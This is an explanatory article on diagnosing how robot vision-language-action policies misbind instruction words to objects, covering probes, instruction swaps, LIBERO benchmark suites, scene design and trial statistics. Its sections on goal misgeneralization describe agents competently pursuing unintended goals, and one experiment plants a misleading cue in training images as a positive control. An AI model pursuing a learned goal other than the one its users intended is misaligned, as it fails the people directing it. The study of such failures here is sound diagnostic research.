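# Diagnosing word-to-percept misbinding in instructed agents with probes and instruction swaps

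## What a wrong choice of object can mean

Robots and simulated agents increasingly take instructions in ordinary language. A language-conditioned policy is a learned controller that maps an instruction, such as "pick up the red one", and a camera view to movement. A robot using such a policy can move straight to an object nobody asked for and pick it up without difficulty. The cause may be a fault in the word-to-percept binding, the learned link between a word in the instruction and something in the current observation. A policy suffers from misbinding when the word does influence the choice, but through the wrong feature, object or place. Misbinding is hard to recognise because several different faults can lead the robot to pick up the same wrong object.

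Suppose that during training, people say "red" only of red blocks and "blue" only of blue balls, and the agent learns to fetch the right object every time. A tester then sets out a red ball and a blue block, two combinations that never occurred in training. When the tester asks for "the red one", the agent fetches the blue block.

An English speaker would take the requested object (the object that the current instruction names) to be the ball, because "red" is a colour word. The training data are consistent with both that meaning and "block". An agent that took "red" to mean "block" would have made no errors until the test, so a perfect training record is no evidence about which meaning the agent learned.

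### Five explanations

The camera, image downscaling or the early layers of the network may lose the difference between red and blue. The word "red" can then attach only to shape, so the agent fetches blocks when told "red".

A wrong choice can also mean that the agent ignores the word. If each training scene held a single object, the agent never needed the instruction and may have learned to choose what to grasp from the scene alone. It would then take the blue block whether it heard "red", "blue" or something unrelated.

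In misbinding proper, the agent sees colour and responds to the colour word, but uses the word to choose by shape. It can also tie the word to a place. If red blocks always stood at the left edge of the table in training, "red" may have come to mean "go left". In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in several robot policies and call it an instruction shortcut. The arm goes to where the named object stood in training, even if the object is now somewhere else.

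A fourth possibility is that the network correctly links "red" with the red ball, but a stronger influence determines the action. In robot experiments, that influence is often a scene shortcut, in which the policy does what training paired with the scene, regardless of the instruction. The arm then goes for the usual target. The invented scene is new, so it has no usual target in this strict sense, and the influence there would have to be something looser, such as a general tendency to grip blocks. The influence can also be an instruction shortcut. A policy may locate the named object correctly and still move to a remembered place.

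Finally, the movement itself may fail. For example, the arm reaches for the ball, but the ball rolls away and the gripper closes on the block beside it.

The table lists what each explanation predicts the invented agent will do in two further trials, and the evidence that would distinguish that explanation from the others. The predictions for misbinding assume that "red" has become attached to shape, and those for the overridden link assume a general pull toward blocks.

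| Explanation | Same scene, told "blue" | A red and a blue block, told "red" | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not perceive colour | Red ball, if the words have attached to shape | Either block, regardless of colour | No response of any kind separates red from blue |
| The word does not register | Blue block again | The same block as when told "blue" | The choice stays put under every instruction, though the agent can tell the colours apart |
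| The word has the wrong link | Red ball | Either block, regardless of colour | The agent can tell the colours apart, yet its choice changes with the word and follows shape |
| The link is right, but something else governs action | Blue block | Red block, since the pull toward blocks no longer favours one object | Weakening the rival influence sends the arm to the red ball |
| The movement fails | Blue block | Red block | The arm first heads for the red ball, and an easier object to grip removes the error |

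Changing the instruction once is not enough to tell these explanations apart. An agent that cannot see colour and an agent whose "red" means "block" give the same answers in both trials, and only a separate test of colour vision can distinguish them. Choosing the blue block when told "blue" looks like success, but three of the five explanations predict it. More than one explanation can also be true at once, since an agent with poor colour vision during training can easily learn a colour word as a word for shape.

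### How an instruction reaches the arm

Telling the explanations apart sometimes requires a look inside the policy, so it helps to know what is there. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) writes the policy as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_t$ the action, and $\theta$ the numbers that training adjusts. The instruction stays the same through the whole episode while the observation changes at every step.

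Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are language-conditioned robot policies usually built on a pretrained model of images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it generates control commands directly, which excludes systems where a language model only selects from ready-made skills. Its history of VLAs starts with CLIPort, which joined a pretrained image-and-text model to a network for moving objects. It continues through Google's RT-1, trained on 130,000 episodes covering 700 tasks, to RT-2, whose backbone had already learned from internet-scale images and text. RT-2's design became the standard, and it creates the expectation that a model that learned what "red" means from the internet will use that knowledge when it controls a robot.

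Inside a VLA everything becomes tokens, the units that a transformer network processes. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) describes a common scheme that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 square patches, 14 pixels on a side, and makes each patch one token. An instruction yields roughly a tenth as many tokens. In the open-source model OpenVLA (*OpenVLA*, 2024), a visual encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts those into the language model's format, and the language model reads image and instruction tokens together. Given one image and the instruction "put eggplant into pot", an example from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), OpenVLA produces seven numbers that describe a small movement of the robot's hand. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and outputs the bins as if they were words.

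Other VLAs output continuous values. The π₀ and π₀.₅ models from the company Physical Intelligence start with random noise and refine it in small steps into a short chunk of movements. Each step adds a correction that depends on the image and the instruction. The noise does not depend on the instruction, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the words can affect the movement only through those corrections.

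*OpenVLA* contains an early hint that a robot policy can have good motor performance without using words correctly. Its developers tried two image-and-text models, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, as the backbone. The resulting policies did about equally well with one object in the scene. On five tasks where the robot had to handle the object named in the instruction from among several, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher.

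As the tokens pass through the layers of the network, each carries a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. Tokens exchange information by attention. For each token $i$ the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and token $i$ then takes in a weighted average of the values of the others:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

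with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. When $\alpha_{ij}$ is large, token $i$ attends strongly to token $j$. In π₀.₅ this gives an instruction two routes to the arm. Image tokens can attend to the word "red", and the action tokens can then read the image tokens; or the action tokens can attend to the word directly, with no image in between. A correct binding to the red ball has to involve the image somewhere. A memory of where red things used to stand does not.

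When a policy reaches for the wrong place, it may have lost track of the requested object, or it may have located the object and had that information overridden. Zhang and colleagues write that behavior alone can't distinguish the two. After they moved the requested object, π₀ and π₀.₅ both mostly sent the arm to the object's old position. In π₀, attention from the object's name didn't follow the object to its new position. In π₀.₅ it did, but the arm usually went to the old position anyway. Attention weights are easy to record, but this result is a reason for care in treating them as an account of what the policy is doing.

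The other common tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that an investigator trains to predict a chosen label from a network's activations. The network is frozen, so only the probe learns. A classifying probe computes $Wh + b$ from an activation vector $h$, which gives one score per label, and returns the label with the highest score. For the invented agent, a probe that recovers "red" or "blue" from the image tokens covering the ball would show that the network encodes the ball's colour. A probe that recovers the word from the instruction tokens would show only that the network encodes the instruction. A binding probe tests more directly whether the agent connects the word to the right object, because its label depends on both the word and the scene. One such label is the side on which the requested object lies.

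In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies by asking for a different visible object in familiar simulated scenes. Two were VLAs and two were of a related type that also learns to predict future images. The policies still went to the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy. Their behavior alone suggested that the new word had not registered, but linear probes recovered the newly named target from the activations with high accuracy. The word had therefore affected the activations, but it is less clear how much further its influence went. A probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores, and it can identify the target from the instruction alone, without any connection to the object in the image.

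### Goal failure or capability failure

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in situations unlike its training. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a high-level goal that is not the intended one. Better planning or perception fixes incompetence, but it can make an agent with the wrong goal worse by helping it pursue that goal more effectively. For example, a sharper camera would help an agent that cannot see red, but if an agent has learned that "red" means "block", the camera would help it find blocks.

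Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the distinction a formal version. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding outcomes, and their idea is to ask whether some reward would explain what the agent does in the new setting. For a trajectory $\tau$ (the sequence of states and actions in one run) they compare two probabilities:

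$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and measures how well the pursuit of some goal explains the run. The right-hand sum runs over "devices" $d$, policies that optimise nothing in particular. The $\eta$ terms are prior weights. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

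The formula gave the expected results in a small grid world. Langosco and colleagues report a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that walked to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck after they moved its starting point. They concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to specify.

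Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise the mistake counts as a capability failure, even if it looks purposeful. Their provisional test of capability is whether a little extra tuning quickly brings out the right behaviour. One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization by skilfully following that partner and repeatedly incurring penalties.

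The case of the agent with the blue block is hard to classify. By the first definition it is clearly a goal failure, because the agent goes straight to a block and "fetch blocks" explains the run very well. By the second, the classification depends on whether the agent could have fetched the red ball on request. If it cannot see colour, it could not have, and the run counts as a capability failure even though the agent moved competently. An overridden link fits the word "goal" best, since the agent has what it needs to comply but acts on something else. A dropped ball is plainly a capability failure.

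Misbinding is hard to classify as either a goal failure or a capability failure. The agent sees colour and can pick up balls, which points to a goal failure. But a language-conditioned policy receives a new goal with every instruction, so one can equally say that its standing goal, to fetch what the words name, is correct and its vocabulary is faulty. Knowing what a word means looks very much like a capability. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every scene. The definition of Shah and colleagues does not decide between them, because it attributes goals from behaviour and does not require the model to represent a goal internally. For anyone who has to repair the agent, the finding that "the word is linked to shape" is more useful than either label, and it holds under both.

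### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In a real experiment similar to the invented example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random position each time. The agent got no instructions, and only the reward marked out the target. In training, "yellow" and "line" always went together, just as "red" and "block" do for the invented agent. The researchers then put the agent in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, leaving out those in which the only way to the gem led through the red line. They described this as generalizing by colour rather than shape, and said it was goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines but good performance if the designer wanted yellow things.

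An agent in a companion experiment learned to seek a location instead. Its reward was a piece of cheese that had always been in the upper right corner, and when the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still ran to the corner.

Two years later, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the gem and line test in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that the agent often could not see one of the objects. The maze program draws each scene at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Taking the gem when no line is visible does not show a preference for colour. The 89% therefore combines two of the five explanations, failure to perceive and attachment to one feature, and the share due to each cannot be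 recovered from that figure.

So they built a cleaner version, with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible after shrinking, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. The seed is the number that determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most agents still strongly favoured the yellow gem over a red line, so the original finding broadly held. When the line was green, however, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

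Their proposed explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either of those grids, and training doesn't favour one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line on a black background, but it can see a yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both, and may then choose by shape.

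If that is right, agents that pick a green line over a red one should also pick the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, though the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. Based on the theory, Ramanauskas and Şimşek also expected agents trained on a pure red line to all behave alike, because those agents had only one grid to use. But when the choice was between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain.

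Many of these agents had learned a cue more specific than "colour", and which cue an agent used could depend on its seed. Two agents trained by the same procedure, with equally good records on the yellow line, can make opposite choices when the features are split between different objects. A diagnosis of one trained network therefore does not carry over to another trained the same way.

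## Setting up scenes and instructions that can tell the explanations apart

Each network therefore needs its own test, in scenes where the five explanations predict different choices. Ordinary success rates rarely come from such scenes. Many benchmarks test a policy in the layouts it was trained on, where the requested object is also the usual target, so an agent can fetch it for any of several reasons.

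Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how well a policy can do with no instruction. They trained a VLA on simulated recordings of a humanoid robot moving objects on a tabletop and hid the instruction throughout. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household scenes, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

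Each model had 50 trials per task, or 1,200 in all, so chance alone could produce a three-point gap. Some individual tasks showed larger gaps than the average. The model with language moved an object from a plate to a bowl in 60% of trials, compared with 26% for the model without it. But the model without language did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet, 70% to 46%.

The model without language is a separately trained network, and its score shows only that a model can reach nearly the same success rate as the ordinary model from the scene alone. The 47.8% is therefore not evidence for or against the ordinary model using the words in its instructions.

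Failure is just as hard to interpret. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several visual encoders in a small policy. With one encoder, success fell to 37.0% on tasks that could be identified only from the instruction, although a classifier trained along with the policy always identified the task correctly from the policy's activations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had identified the task but lacked the visual detail to carry it out. That may be right, but the instruction feeds into those activations, so the classifier could have identified the task from the words alone. A policy that had linked the words to the wrong objects could have produced both results.

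### How much an instruction can add

A short derivation by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explains why training can leave a policy with so little use for language. Write $v$ for the camera images, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the images are known. The mutual information $I(a;\ell \mid v)$ measures how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action, again with the images known. It has two equivalent forms:

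$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v,a).$$

An instruction is one sentence from a list, so its entropy is never negative. Dropping the last term therefore gives an upper limit:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

An instruction that an observer could have guessed from the scene adds almost nothing to the prediction of the action. This carries over to training, because a policy that learns from demonstrations is penalised by the negative log-probability it gives to the demonstrated action. The lowest average penalty is $H(a \mid v,\ell)$ for a policy with access to the instruction and $H(a \mid v)$ for one without. Call these $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}$. If $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$, then

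$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose that people asked for the red block in 99% of the training episodes with a certain scene and for the blue ball in the other 1%. The entropy of the instruction is

$$0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} + 0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

If the instruction is to fetch the block in 99% of episodes and the ball in the rest, a policy that ignores the instruction can come within 0.08 bits of the best possible loss. Such a policy can always fetch the block and be wrong only in the ball episodes. With ten equally likely goals in one scene, the entropy of the goal is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction is right one time in ten.

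The 3.32 bits apply to the opening of an episode. Training uses every frame, and once the arm hangs over the ball, the picture alone reveals the task. Xu and colleagues assume that episodes with different instructions share only a few similar frames, which would make the average number of bits over all frames small even in a scene with many goals. A tester should therefore start from a state that gives no hint of the task and look at the arm's first choice.

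Lian and colleagues derived the same inequality and tried to estimate $H(\ell \mid v)$ for one set of tasks by having a VLA predict the instruction from the image. Their ordinary model's average penalty was 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The set has only ten tasks, and the entropy of a whole instruction can't exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, so the estimate mostly reflects how badly that model predicts text. A simpler check is to train a classifier to predict the task from the first frame alone. When Chen and colleagues did this, the classifier was right 8.6% of the time on the same ten tasks, which is about chance. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

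The bound shows that a policy can ignore language with little penalty, but not that training will produce such a policy. Xu and colleagues add that such a policy is simpler and that training from a random start therefore drifts toward it, which is plausible but does not follow from the bound.

Another pilot experiment by Lian and colleagues shows that training loss is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. On two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, the loss was 0.13 for a model trained without language and 0.08 for the same design trained with it. They call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, whose simulated scenes look different from the recordings, the model without language almost never succeeded, while the model with language succeeded in 55.2% of trials.

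### Which LIBERO tasks leave the goal open

Much of the evidence on misbinding comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a single robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) divides its tasks into suites, and the usual evaluation covers four of them with ten tasks each. Training and testing use the same tasks, objects and sentence patterns. The success rates in the table are from a further pilot by Lian and colleagues, who trained two models on all four suites, one with instructions and one without.

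| Suite | What differs between tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the bowl to be moved starts | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | Which object to pick up, and the arrangement of the others | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Goal | Only the goal, with the same objects in the same places | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| Long | Longer tasks with several steps | 86.0% | 92.0% |

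LIBERO-Goal is the only LIBERO suite in which the scene doesn't determine the task. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with their much smaller policy. Without language, its success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on Goal and by at most 11.2 points on any other suite. In the plain version of the RoboTwin 2.0 scenes, it did slightly better without language (78.5%) than with it (75.8%), but they trained with a single random seed, and a gap that small may not reappear with another.

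A high score on LIBERO-Goal shows that a policy responds to the instructions, but it doesn't distinguish correct binding from an instruction shortcut. The objects always stand in the same places, so the policy could treat each sentence as a label for one of ten memorised movements and never locate the named object.

LIBERO-Object has the opposite weakness. In training, each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout identifies the task. But a tester can ask for one of the other objects, since they are also in view. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found five usable alternative instructions per scene. The suite is therefore a poor measure of whether a policy follows language but a good test of whether it relies on a scene shortcut.

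LIBERO-Spatial is of little use for testing colour or shape words. Its scenes often contain two identical bowls, as *AxisGuide* (2026) points out, and these differ only in position. All ten tasks also end with a bowl on a plate, so you can't tell from the final state which instruction the policy followed.

Training data can vary the layout and also include scenes that don't reveal the goal without the instruction. Xu and colleagues use a simulated benchmark in which each scene contains four objects drawn at random from 25, and the instruction picks one of the four and one of two containers. If both containers are always present, there are eight equally likely requests, or 3 bits of uncertainty, and a policy has no fixed location to memorise.

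### Building a scene with a real choice

Both candidate objects should be familiar, within reach and visible in the downscaled image that the network receives. The tester can check familiarity and reach by putting each object on the table alone and asking for it. If the arm can't pick up a red ball that is alone on the table, its choice of the blue block when both are present is weak evidence about how the agent interprets the word "red".

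The instruction should change by one word. If it changes in other ways, a change in behaviour may be a reaction to unfamiliar phrasing. In simulation and on a real robot, Jiang and colleagues used the sentence "pick up the … and place it in the basket" and filled the gap with six different targets in each scene. They kept the layout and the robot's posture the same.

The starting state should be identical under every instruction. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) uses the same eight starting states for all the instructions in a scene. Policies such as π₀.₅ also begin each movement from random noise, so a tester should reuse the same noise under both instructions. Otherwise the arm's choice may change because of the noise rather than the word. The tester should then repeat the pair with fresh noise. The match lasts only until the first movement, because the two runs then produce different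 images.

Next, colour, shape and place have to vary independently. Take the invented agent that learned "red" from red blocks and "blue" from blue balls, and four scenes:

- A has a red ball on the left and a blue block on the right.
- B has the same two objects with their sides exchanged.
- C has a red block on the left and a blue ball on the right.
- D has the objects of C with their sides exchanged.

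The table gives the side to which the arm goes in scenes A, B, C and D, in that order.

| How the agent chooses | Told "red" | Told "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| By colour, as an English speaker would | left, right, left, right | right, left, right, left |
| By shape, with "red" for blocks and "blue" for balls | right, left, left, right | left, right, right, left |
| By place, with "red" for left and "blue" for right | left, left, left, left | right, right, right, right |
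| Always a block, whatever the word | right, left, left, right | right, left, left, right |
| Always the left side, whatever the word | left, left, left, left | left, left, left, left |

No two rows match in all eight cells. In scene A, an agent that goes left for "red" and right for "blue" could be choosing by colour or by place. Scene B separates those two rules, which is why left and right are counterbalanced. Scenes C and D contain only combinations from training, so errors there point to a problem other than the choice between colour and shape. The second row also fits an agent that can't see colour, so colour vision still needs a separate test.

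Everyday objects that have a typical colour can interfere with tests that cross colour and shape. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for instance turning a banana purple, and asked six image-and-text models to name the colour. The models usually gave the colour in the picture. For objects with a typical colour, the probability of that answer fell by 0.04 to 0.09 when the question named the object, for instance using "banana" instead of "object". There was no such drop for cars and cups, which have no typical colour. Plain blocks or cups are therefore safer than fruit for testing colour words.

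The object positions also need checking against the training data. When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, π₀.₅ closed its gripper on it in 42 of 200 episodes. In some of these, the new position matched the target's position in another training task, so the model could have moved the arm to a memorized location. They excluded those episodes, which left 29.

A tester should also decide which scenes are usable before seeing the policy's choices, because it is easy to discard inconvenient scenes afterwards. *Same Goal, Different Words* dropped a planned two-bin scene before collecting results from the learned policies, because a scripted controller couldn't produce a suitable start. The experiment also records which starts already satisfy the request, since a policy that did nothing would otherwise get credit for them.

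### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the arm goes to the red object in a fraction $p_1$ of the trials with "red" and $p_2$ of those with "blue", with $n$ trials for each word. The approximate 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

When both rates are near one half, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 50 trials per word and about 10 points with 200, because halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

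Planning for exactly that margin is optimistic, because with 50 trials per word an experiment would detect a true difference of 20 points only about half the time. The tester needs about 100 trials per word for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 400 for the same chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

Real-robot experiments are often much smaller. In Xu and colleagues' test of picking up unfamiliar objects, their policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and π₀.₅ in 11 of 20. The p-value for that 30-percentage-point difference was 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Over all 110 trials per policy, which included other conditions, the policies succeeded 90 and 63 times, and the p-value was 0.00012.

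Comparing many tasks separately also risks mistaking chance differences for real ones. In the RoboCasa pilot, each of the 24 tasks had 50 trials per model, and the gap between the models exceeded 20 points on three tasks. The model with language did better on two of these and worse on the third. Chance alone would produce about one gap that large on average. The tasks with the biggest gaps are worth repeating with new trials, but the first results aren't enough to tell whether language matters in them.

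Extreme rates need fewer trials. If a policy chooses the requested object in 19 of 20 trials with one word and in none of 20 with the other, its choice almost certainly depends on the word. But zero out of 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so it doesn't show that the policy never makes that choice.

The formula assumes independent trials. A policy without randomness will make the same choice every time from the same start, so repeating the trial adds nothing. In one of Xie and Alanwar's tests, the 450 episodes came from only 50 distinct starts (ten scenes with five starting states each), each run with nine alternative instructions, so their margin of about 5 points is probably too narrow. Since both instructions share a start, it is better to treat the two trials as a pair and count how often the choice changed.

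### Cues in conflict

Xie and Alanwar borrowed a method from research on human perception. They gave a model two cues, made them disagree, and inferred the influence of each from the response. In their first experiment, six image-and-text models had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blurred spot, and a sentence gave its position as a range. If $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_t$ are the typical errors with the image alone and the text alone, an ideal observer with bell-shaped errors gives the image a weight of

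$$w_v = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_t^2}.$$

All six models gave the image more weight when it was the more reliable cue, but they adjusted by only 11% to 82% as much as the ideal observer, after a correction for the flat range in the text. However, between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, so an average weight of 0.3 on the image could mean that a model copied the text in most trials and read the image in the rest. Averaging a robot arm's endpoint over trials creates the same problem, because the average can fall halfway between two objects, at a point the arm may never have reached.

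An instruction-swap test for robot policies keeps the starting state fixed, substitutes the instruction of another task, and records which task the policy completes. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, did what the new instruction asked in 97% of episodes. Paraphrasing the instruction left the rate unchanged, while deleting 30% of the words lowered it to 67%. With gibberish or no text, the policy carried out a default task, such as turning on the stove. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the scene's own task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the requested one in 0% to 1%. A single version trained on all the suites behaved the same way on both.

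π₀.₅ matched OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, again with 97%, and differed on LIBERO-Object. There it completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in the remaining 42%. The layout gives away the task equally well for both policies, so the bound alone can't explain the difference. Xie and Alanwar attribute it to the way the two were trained.

### Planting a misleading cue

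A tester who finds no scene shortcut needs to know that the tests would have detected one. To check this, the tester can run them on a positive control, a policy deliberately given the fault. Testers usually make one by planting a misleading cue in the training data, then check that the tests detect the policy's reliance on it.

Xie and Alanwar added such a cue to LIBERO-Goal, where the task normally can't be inferred from the scene. They painted a coloured square in a corner of every training image from the main camera, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square was 32 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide image, and random cropping could trim it but left its colour visible. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenVLA on 428 demonstrations with the square and another on the same demonstrations without it. Both runs lasted 15,005 steps and used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small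 set of added weights while the original network stays frozen.

If a policy stops using language whenever the image predicts the task, the policy trained with squares should have followed the square instead of the words. It was tested with the square for the scene's original task, with no square, and with the square for the newly requested task. The comparison policy was tested only without a square. Each of these four conditions had 3,150 episodes.

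The square had almost no effect. When it indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for the comparison policy. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square in 7% to 8% of episodes, against 3% to 6% for the comparison policy. Removing the square or changing its colour never shifted the results by more than 5 points.

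Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that OpenVLA could already use instructions before fine-tuning, so it learned to fit the data from the words first, which left no error for the square to reduce. The information bound is compatible with this. When every image contains a square, the square and the instruction make each other redundant. Either cue is enough for a low loss, and the bound doesn't determine which one the model will learn to use.

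Language may have had a head start, or the square may have been too hard to learn. The square covered less than 2% of one camera's image, and neither training run made it the only cue to the task. A third run with blank instructions would have helped distinguish these explanations by showing whether a model can learn the square at all from this kind of fine-tuning.

The experiment failed as a positive control because the policy never acquired the fault. It shows the need to confirm that a policy relies on a planted cue before using that cue to judge other tests. One way to make the policy rely on the square would be to blank the instruction in some training episodes, so that the policy needs the square. A ready-made alternative is OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Object. It follows the layout almost every time, so a procedure that finds no scene shortcut in it isn't working.

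## Swapping the instruction and scoring the choice

Once the scenes are ready, the tester can run the instruction swap. If the arm reliably goes to a different object after the swap, the change in wording caused the change in choice. If it goes to the same object, the tester needs to run a few more conditions to find out why.

### Five instructions from one starting state

Take the scene with the red ball and the blue block. From the same starting state, the tester gives the invented agent each of these instructions:

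- the original, "pick up the red one"
- the swap, "pick up the blue one"
- an empty string
- the original sentence with a random noun, such as "pick up the umbrella"
- a random sentence, such as "the lamp is next to the river"

The empty string shows which object the agent takes based on the scene alone. If the agent takes the ball as often after "red" as after no instruction, the word probably didn't affect the choice. But policies are rarely trained on empty instructions, and some move badly when given one. The random noun keeps the familiar form of a command, while the random sentence still looks like language but is unrelated to the task. If the agent takes the same object in all three cases, that object is very likely its default in the scene.

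These conditions can't replace the swap. A lower success rate with nonsense instructions shows that words have some effect on behaviour, but not that they direct the arm to the object they name.

The tester should also record which object the arm took in every trial. Papers often score the nonsense conditions by success on the original task, so a failure can mean that the arm took another object, dropped the right one or never moved.

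### What counts as a choice

To succeed at a task, a robot must both choose the right object and handle it properly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *InstructMove*. In their simulated benchmark, the robot can pick up any of several objects, and only the instruction determines which one it should take. GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, brought its gripper close to the right object in 76 of 100 episodes but lifted it in only 17. The policy's usual problem was its grip, but the success rate alone would suggest that it seldom followed the instruction.

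Zhao and colleagues count a choice when the gripper comes within a set distance of the object. Jiang and colleagues count a committed approach or an attempt to handle the object as a choice. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) count gripper contact with the object.

When choices are scored by distance or contact, one trial can count for two objects. In one group of tasks from LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues' benchmark, π₀ touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the usual target in 37.1%. These figures add up to 108%, so π₀ touched both objects in at least 8% of trials. *ManipScope* (2026) runs each instruction, including an empty one, ten times and records only the first object the robot displaces. Each trial then counts for at most one object, although an arm can nudge one object on its way to another. It is safest to record both the first object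 touched and the object lifted, and to allow "neither" as a result.

### The difference between two rates

The invented agent takes the red ball in a share $p$ of trials when told "red" and a share $q$ when told "blue". An agent with the correct binding has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so $p - q = +1$. An agent that uses "red" for blocks and "blue" for balls has $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, so $p - q = -1$. An agent that ignores the word takes the ball equally often after either instruction, so $p - q = 0$.

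An agent that can't see colour can also score $-1$, if it has learned to link the words to shape. A score of 0 is consistent with an agent that links "red" to the right object but always chooses the block because of a stronger preference for blocks. Reporting the two rates as well as the difference helps, since $p = q = 0$ points to a fixed preference for the block and $p = q = 0.5$ may be a random choice.

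Intermediate values are easier to interpret if the tester runs the two instructions in pairs, with the same start and the same noise. Assume that the arm always takes one of the two objects. Let $c$ be the share of pairs in which the agent gets both requests right, $r$ the share in which it gets both wrong, and $s$ the share in which it takes the ball both times. Then

$$p = c + s, \qquad q = r + s, \qquad p - q = c - r.$$

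A difference of 0.3 can therefore come from an agent that obeys both words in 30% of pairs and never reverses them, or from one that obeys both in 65% of pairs and reverses them in 35%. Distinguishing these agents requires counting the obeyed and reversed pairs separately.

If the arm sometimes takes neither object, the tester should also calculate the difference for the block. For example, an agent might take the ball in 60% of trials when told "red", and take nothing in the other "red" trials or when told "blue". The difference is then 0.6 for the ball and 0 for the block. The agent may have learned only one of the words, or it may be unable to grip the block.

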